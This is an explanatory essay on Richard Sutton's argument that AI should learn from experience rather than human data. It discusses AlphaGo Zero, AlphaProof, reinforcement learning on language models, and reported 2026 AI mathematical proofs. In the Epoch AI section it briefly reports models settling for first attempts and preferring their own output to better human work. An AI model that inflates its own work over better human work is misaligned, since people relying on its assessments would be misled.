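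A smaller figure might still be far beyond any computer, so the larger problem with Trask's estimate is that Sutton isn't proposing to rerun evolution. Sutton would leave out knowledge about the world but keep learning algorithms that people have designed. Trask is right that evolution has prepared human babies' brains for language and social learning. But nobody knows how much of that preparation an artificial agent would need, and his estimate doesn't help answer that question.

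Trask also doubts that developers are running out of human data. He compares the 100 to 200 terabytes used to train a leading LLM with the 180 zettabytes that the world has digitized. He writes the second figure as 180 trillion terabytes, but it should be 180 billion. The corrected figure is roughly a billion times what developers use, which matches one of the two ratios he gives (the other is a million). Hospital and company records may well contain a great deal worth learning, but the number of bytes doesn't measure how much, since a second copy of a film adds as many bytes as the first.

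Rogers thinks that AI for language cannot do without people. A Go program can generate as many games as it needs and select which positions to practise, but people have to write the text that a language model learns from, and its quality depends on why they wrote it. She argues that scaling has made developers more dependent on human knowledge, and points out that they now choose training data to raise scores on particular tests. She likens this to the old practice of writing hundreds of language patterns by hand.

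Sutton could answer that an agent might learn language by talking to people. Rogers worries about whom its mistakes would harm. If a company lets a customer service chatbot learn on the job, its errors harm the customers. She and Sutton agree that LLMs rely heavily on human knowledge, but he wants to replace that knowledge with experience, while she wants the field to credit and reward the people who supply it.

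### What discovery requires

In the 2026 speech, Sutton gives his most direct answer to whether an LLM can discover anything. He tells an old joke about a reviewer who finds a researcher's work both novel and good, except that the good parts aren't novel and the novel parts aren't good. He thinks this applies to generative AI, including LLMs and image generators. Its output is good when it follows the training data and novel when it comes from randomness in the generation process, but "never both at the same time".

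He says discovery needs variation, evaluation and selective retention. You try many things, see which work and keep the best. An LLM has variation because it can answer the same question differently each time. But if it has learned only by imitation, it has no way to evaluate its answers, so even a good new idea "flickers away and is lost".

That last remark is hard to reconcile with the joke. If a good new idea can appear and then be lost because nothing evaluates it, the output was briefly both novel and good. Sutton also says that useful variation is usually partly informed, since a good scientist doesn't pick theories at random, and human text could supply that information. His argument therefore shows that an LLM needs a way to test its ideas, which is a much smaller problem than being unable to have any.

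Sutton accepts that the test can come from outside the model. He calls the whole process a discovery when a user asks for several pictures and keeps the best one. He also accepts that some language models have been extended beyond imitation, and he includes Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, among the systems that have found things both novel and good. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* explains that code either passes its tests or fails them, so better solutions can be selected. The article leaves open how far this can go where success is harder to test.

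In a thought experiment on Sutton's behalf, Patel says an LLM trained on everything written before 1900 probably wouldn't come up with relativity. Khurram Javed similarly told Sequoia Capital that someone like Einstein takes in existing knowledge, builds new abstractions from experience and plans with them, a skill he called "totally missing" from current systems. Neither reports an actual experiment. In Javed's description, Einstein also learns from other people first, which is closer to Patel's plan for LLMs than to an agent that begins with nothing.

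### Synthetic data

If human text is running out, developers can have computers produce more. One of the Sequoia hosts asked Sutton whether generating this synthetic data was a general method that uses computation, as the bitter lesson recommends. He said no and called it "just a big mistake".

Javed's reason was that somebody has to decide which synthetic data is good. He said he could easily write a program that produced endless data and made a system worse. The host suggested using the loss curve, a running measure of a model's errors, to decide. Javed asked who would generate the data if all the engineers at the big labs went on holiday. He gave the example of a drone that finds its way by echolocation, like a bat. Making useful synthetic data for it would first require hiring experts who understood the problem, whereas the drone could learn by flying. He said even data from 50 different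 universes wouldn't help unless people had worked out the task first.

Sutton objected that generated data is inaccurate, because the program producing it describes a small, simplified world and will miss things like the wear in a robot's motors. Rogers objects to synthetic text because the model writing it still depends on the same human knowledge.

The host's suggestion is better than Javed allowed. Choosing between two datasets by a measure of error doesn't require an engineer, as long as there is a reliable test to measure against. For the drone, that test would have to include real flights, and learning from their results is already a form of learning from experience. For a computer program, though, the developer can run the code and throw away whatever fails. AlphaZero's games against itself were also data that no person supplied, and the rules of the game determined who had won. Sutton's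 criticism is strongest where people have to judge the data or where the simulated world leaves out something important, and much weaker where a computer can check the result.

### Children, squirrels and seal hunters

Sutton prefers to use infants as his model of learning. He told Patel that they wave their hands and move their eyes without anyone showing them which movements to make. Patel thought that children imitate, for instance when they try to make the sounds their mothers make. Sutton agreed that a child may want to make the same sound, but said the child has no examples of the actions that produce it. He also said, without naming any studies, that psychologists don't recognize imitation as a basic animal learning process. When Patel brought up school, Sutton withdrew the word "never" and called formal schooling an exception that animals such as squirrels don't share.

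Sutton and Javed explained the point better to Sequoia Capital, saying that a teacher can tell you that the capital of France is Paris but can't tell you how to move your muscles to say it. If Javed moved his mouth and tongue exactly as Sutton does, he would make a different sound because their bodies are different. An LLM's training text, by contrast, shows it exactly which tokens it should produce.

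Patel's counterexample came from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. To live by hunting seals in the Arctic, you have to make the bait, find the seal and prepare the meat so that it doesn't poison you. Henrich argues that nobody could work all this out alone. Young hunters copy their elders, perhaps with small changes, and the skill accumulates over generations. Sutton replied, "I think about it the same way." He conceded that this kind of learning may distinguish people from many animals, but called it "a small thing on top of basic trial-and-error learning". In 2026 he went further and told Sequoia Capital that language and learning from others are "extremely important".

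A commenter under *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* thought the two men were talking past each other, because Patel's model of intelligence was science and engineering while Sutton's was the infant. That explains much of their disagreement. A young seal hunter can copy the steps from an elder, and Henrich is right that the hunter would never have invented them all. But the hunter still has to learn by trial how to throw a harpoon, as Sutton argues.

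But it matters which of these we mean by "discover like we can". Sutton said that if we understood a squirrel, we would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence. One of the Sequoia hosts pointed out that the human brain has probably changed little in 10,000 years, and Sutton agreed that it was "fundamentally the same machine". People 10,000 years ago did not build rockets, so most of the difference must come from what later generations inherited. Trask says animals keep getting hit by cars because those that learn the danger struggle to pass it on, so each generation has to learn it again.

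Sutton's own account of discovery allows for this. In a community of seal hunters, people try different methods, the results show which ones work, and the next generation imitates those. A child who only imitated would discover nothing, but the community needs imitation to keep its discoveries.

Javed told Sequoia Capital that he wants agents to learn from human culture as part of their experience. Sutton puts more weight on agents inheriting from each other. He told Patel that every child has to learn about the world again, whereas developers could let one digital agent learn and then copy it as a starting point for the next. He thought this would save much more than learning from people. Such a copy would contain discoveries it hadn't made, so he can't object to inherited knowledge if the agent can go on testing and changing it. But he sees a danger in agents taking in knowledge from other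 agents while they run. The knowledge an agent brings back might contain something like a virus, and he warned that "you can lose your mind this way".

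## What AI systems have discovered, with and without human data

If human knowledge holds AI systems back, systems that start with less of it should discover more. Results in the board game Go fit this prediction well, but results in mathematics don't, because the most important discoveries there have come from language models, which start with a great deal of human data. The table lists the main cases, roughly in order of how much human data each system used.

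| System | What people supplied | What it generated | What it found that people had not |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | The rules of Go, a search method, the symmetries of the board | 29 million games in its longer run | New corner sequences, and stronger play than any earlier program |
| AlphaProof (2024) | About 100,000 proofs and a proof checker | About 100 million more proofs | Unfamiliar ways of proving things, but for problems with known solutions |
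| Small LLMs after reinforcement learning (2025) | Human text, and problems with known answers | Many attempts at each problem | Almost nothing that the same models couldn't find before |
| OpenAI's unreleased model (2026) | About 4,000 research problems, and the earlier mathematics its papers cite | 722 manuscripts | Solutions or progress on 372 problems |

### AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero, the predecessor of AlphaZero, played only Go. It started with random weights and saw no human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes how it taught itself.

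Its neural network looks at a position and produces a probability for each move, p, and a forecast of the winner, v. Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations, which follow promising lines of play and use the network to judge the positions they reach. Good moves get more visits, and the share of visits gives a new set of probabilities, π, which is usually better than the network's first guess. After the game, the program adjusts the network's weights, θ, to reduce this quantity:

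loss = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the actual result, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The first term penalizes errors in predicting the winner, the second penalizes differences between the network's move probabilities and those from the search, and the third keeps the weights small. A better network improves the search, which then gives the network better moves to learn from. An LLM's initial training uses the same kind of logarithmic score as the second term, but the LLM learns to match text that people wrote, while AlphaGo Zero learned to match the results of its own search.

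The first run lasted three days and 4.9 million games. After 36 hours the program was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had trained for several months before beating the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. After 72 hours it beat AlphaGo Lee 100 games to 0. A second run, with a larger network, took 40 days and 29 million games. The resulting program won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals.

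The researchers also trained an identical network to predict the moves of human experts. It played better than AlphaGo Zero at first, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours, despite remaining worse at predicting human moves. This is good evidence for Sutton's distinction between mimicking people and working out what to do. It doesn't test the mixed approach that Patel defends, because the other network learned only by imitation. AlphaGo Master comes closer, as it started from human games and then learned by self-play. But Master also used hand-designed board features, so its defeat doesn't show how much harm the human games did, if any.

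AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many of the standard corner sequences that professionals play, then came to prefer previously unknown variations. It learned ladders, long capturing sequences that people learn early, only much later in its training.

The researchers list the knowledge of Go they built in. The program knew the legal moves, when a game ends and how to score it. Its network was structured to match the 19 × 19 board. It also used the fact that a position keeps its value when rotated or reflected, and people chose its search method and a network design from image recognition. But the researchers left out a rule of thumb that all earlier programs had used, which stopped a player from filling its own "eyes", the enclosed empty points that keep a group of stones alive. Building in the symmetries can't rule out a good move because they always hold in Go, but the rule about eyes could, since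 it is only usually right.

### AlphaProof

AlphaProof, from Google DeepMind, writes proofs in a formal language so that a computer can check every step. According to Silver and Sutton, it started with about 100,000 human proofs and generated about 100 million more by working with the proof checker. They describe it as the first program to win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

Like the rules of Go in self-play, AlphaProof's checker determines without a person whether an attempt has worked. But the human proofs may have mattered far out of proportion to their 0.1% share if AlphaProof needed them to get started. Finding out would require a run without them.

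AlphaProof is also weaker evidence of discovery than AlphaGo Zero. Olympiad problems already have known solutions, so AlphaProof found no new theorems. Silver and Sutton stress its method, which they call "quite different" from that of human mathematicians.

### Reinforcement learning on top of a language model

When developers train an LLM with reinforcement learning, the model typically makes several attempts at a problem, and a computer rewards the attempts that reach the right answer or pass a set of tests. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether this teaches a model to solve anything it couldn't solve before. They compared models of 7 to 32 billion weights before and after this training, on mathematics, programming and problems that include pictures.

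Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If the model has a chance p of solving a particular problem on each attempt, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts, so pass@256 can reveal an ability that a single attempt would almost always miss.

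Reinforcement learning made the models much more reliable without widening the range of problems they could solve. On one set of competition problems, training raised the share that a 7-billion-parameter model solved on a single attempt from 10.2% to 28.3%, but lowered the share it solved at least once in 256 attempts from 69.1% to 63.9%. Given enough attempts, the original model could solve 23 of the 30 problems from a 2024 American mathematics contest. The trained model could solve 19, all of them among those 23. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved one that the original had missed and missed four that the original had solved.

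A model can guess a numerical answer by luck, so the researchers read the reasoning behind some of the rarest successes. On one set of school-level problems, the original model had at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 they checked. They also found that the trained model's answers were ones the original model was already fairly likely to produce, though they tested this on only two problems.

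Yue and colleagues contrast LLMs with AlphaGo Zero. Programs that learn Go can start from random play and keep improving. An LLM needs human text before it can earn rewards, as Patel pointed out, but the same text keeps its attempts close to what it can already do, so the researchers call it a "double-edged sword". Sutton had only speculated about why starting from human knowledge locks researchers in, and this constraint is one way it could also lock in the model.

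Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain how this happens in a common training method. The model makes a group of attempts, and the method calculates how strongly to encourage or discourage each one:

signal = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a problem, and a correct one earns a reward of 1. If one attempt is correct, it gets a signal of about +2.6 and each of the others gets about −0.4. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average and every signal is zero, so the model learns nothing from problems that are slightly too hard for it, which it would have to solve to make progress.

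They address this by adding a small amount of imitation. In each of three rounds, they picked 20 problems at the edge of a model's ability, trained it briefly on a teacher model's worked solutions, and then resumed reinforcement learning. Across five models, reinforcement learning alone lowered pass@256 by an average of 0.5 percentage points, while the combined method raised it by 9.8. Yue and colleagues had similarly found that a model trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger LLM, could solve more problems than its base model.

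These results challenge Sutton's view, because imitation extended what the models could do and trial and error didn't. They don't entirely favour imitation, since DeepSeek-R1 gained much of its own skill through reinforcement learning. But they suggest that a learner that has reached the limit of its ability may need an example from a more capable one, much as Patel argued.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) defends the opposite view, that reinforcement learning creates abilities the original model lacked. It argues that training on simple steps lets a model build long chains of reasoning it could not produce before. A model that got each step of a 50-step proof right 60% of the time would complete the proof about once in 120 billion attempts. If training raised its accuracy on each step to 99%, it would succeed about 60% of the time. It would then be able to prove something it would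 practically never have proved before, even if one could say it had only become better at things it could already do.

Yue and colleagues concede that, with astronomically many attempts, even random text would eventually contain a correct answer, so what counts as already "in" a model depends on how many attempts you allow. They also left open whether much more training would give a model abilities it lacked at the start, and Cai and colleagues cite work in which longer, carefully controlled training did. All these experiments used fairly small models on problems with known answers, so they provide little evidence about what the largest systems can do with open problems.

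### The mathematics of autumn 2026

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI's model had attempted about 4,000 research problems, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026), so it solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven. Dent reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent.

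One manuscript proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed. The conjecture concerns approximate answers to problems that are too hard to solve exactly. In one such problem, Max Cut, you divide the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. A known efficient method always gets at least about 88% of the best possible number. The conjecture implies that guaranteeing a higher percentage is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient method can do it unless a huge family of other problems thought to be hard can also be solved efficiently.

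The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards such a proof for years. Her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, published her text messages about this one in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). She says the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code". A code here is a way of writing a short message as a much longer one, so that a test can detect errors by reading only a few symbols. She recognized neither of the usual codes in the proof, and called the new one "alien craziness". The proof checker Lean has verified the result.

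Other results that day also went against what experts expected. In 2007, Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg had asked whether a suitable source of yes-or-no answers would let a quantum computer carry out any quantum operation efficiently. The model proved that it would, though most researchers had thought otherwise. The model also found a faster way to multiply matrices, using a completely different approach from earlier records.

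The model still worked from human mathematics. Moshkovitz complained that the Unique Games paper mentions a lot of earlier work without explaining why it applies. People had also posed the problems, and in some cases were already close to solving them. Aaronson says many of his colleagues had been getting close to another of the results, about the limits of simple quantum circuits. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes three computer scientists who hurried to publish their own milestone as rumours of the AI proof spread.

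More proofs followed in November. The mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, which extends an 1859 conjecture about the function that governs how prime numbers are distributed. Aaronson (2026) reported in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean code. In the title, he mocks "stochastic parrots", a 2021 phrase that dismissed LLMs as mere repeaters of text.

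A few days later, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved the conjecture VP ≠ VNP on the same day, according to *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026). The conjecture concerns two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. Both add up the same products and differ only in the signs, but the determinant is easy to calculate, and the conjecture was that the permanent is not. Anthropic showed that for an n × n grid, the number of additions and multiplications needed to calculate the permanent must grow at least as fast as exp(c(log n)^(4/3)), for some constant c. This eventually exceeds any fixed power of n, since n^5, for example, equals exp(5 log n). OpenAI proved a slightly weaker bound, with 5/4 in place of 4/3.

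These results show that a system that starts from human text can still discover important things, but not how much the text and reinforcement learning each contributed. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* calls the October system an "internal frontier model", a term that doesn't indicate the balance between the two.

They also bear on Sutton's wish to see how discovering is done, because people can't learn much about how to find the next theorem from a proof that nobody understands, even if it establishes its own. Moshkovitz found the Unique Games paper impossible to read without help from an AI model, and Aaronson wrote the day after the release that people had understood hardly any of the proofs.

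### Known rules and learned models

Sutton had an explanation for such successes before the autumn results appeared. In 2025, he told Patel that mathematics is "more like standard planning", whereas "the empirical world has to be learned". In August 2026, he told Sequoia Capital that games and mathematics are cases where "we know the model". The rules of Go determine the next position after any move, and Lean determines where each step of a proof leads. He thinks AI still lacks the ability to learn such a model for itself and then plan with it.

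AlphaGo Zero played much better when it used the rules of Go to search ahead. Silver and colleagues tested its network with and without the search, using Elo ratings, on which a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. The program was rated 5,185 with the search and 3,055 without it, which is slightly below the rating of the 2015 version of AlphaGo that had beaten the European champion. The search could look many moves ahead because the program had the exact rules. An agent that had to learn the rules of its world could make mistakes when predicting ahead. If it predicted each step correctly 95% of the time, it would predict all the steps of a 20-step plan correctly only about 36% of the time.

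But known rules explain less about research mathematics. Logicians wrote down the rules of proof long ago, and a computer could in principle list every valid proof until it reached the one you wanted, but there are far too many for this to work in practice. The hard part is finding a promising idea, such as the new code in the Unique Games proof. That code looks like a counterexample, at least in mathematics, to Javed's claim that current systems can't form new abstractions and plan with them.

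Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, tested AI on empirical research, where Sutton's distinction implies it should do worse because nobody knows the result of an experiment until they run it. On eight open-ended problems in AI research, the model being tested designed the experiments and drew conclusions, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments. They compared Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with the best attempt on each problem among 24 human experts. Opus 5.5 used computation for experiments 2.3 times as efficiently, and this efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

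In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Epoch AI (2026) gave six recent models tasks from its own research and graded the results by hand. No model met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% of that standard and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to identify the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

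Unknown rules can't be the whole explanation for these failures, because Opus 5.5 did well on experiments whose results nobody knew in advance. Of the many differences between the two studies, the way work was evaluated seems especially relevant. In *TasteVal*, the models could learn from the results of their experiments, and the researchers could measure progress. Epoch AI's tasks required judging which findings mattered and whether a draft was good enough, and the models judged badly. This fits Sutton's view that discovery requires evaluation better than his distinction between known and learned models.

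His distinction may matter more in the physical world. An AI experiment may finish in hours and can be repeated exactly, while a robot's motors wear out and a drug trial takes years. Neither study tested an agent that had to learn how a physical system behaves and then use that knowledge to make a long plan.
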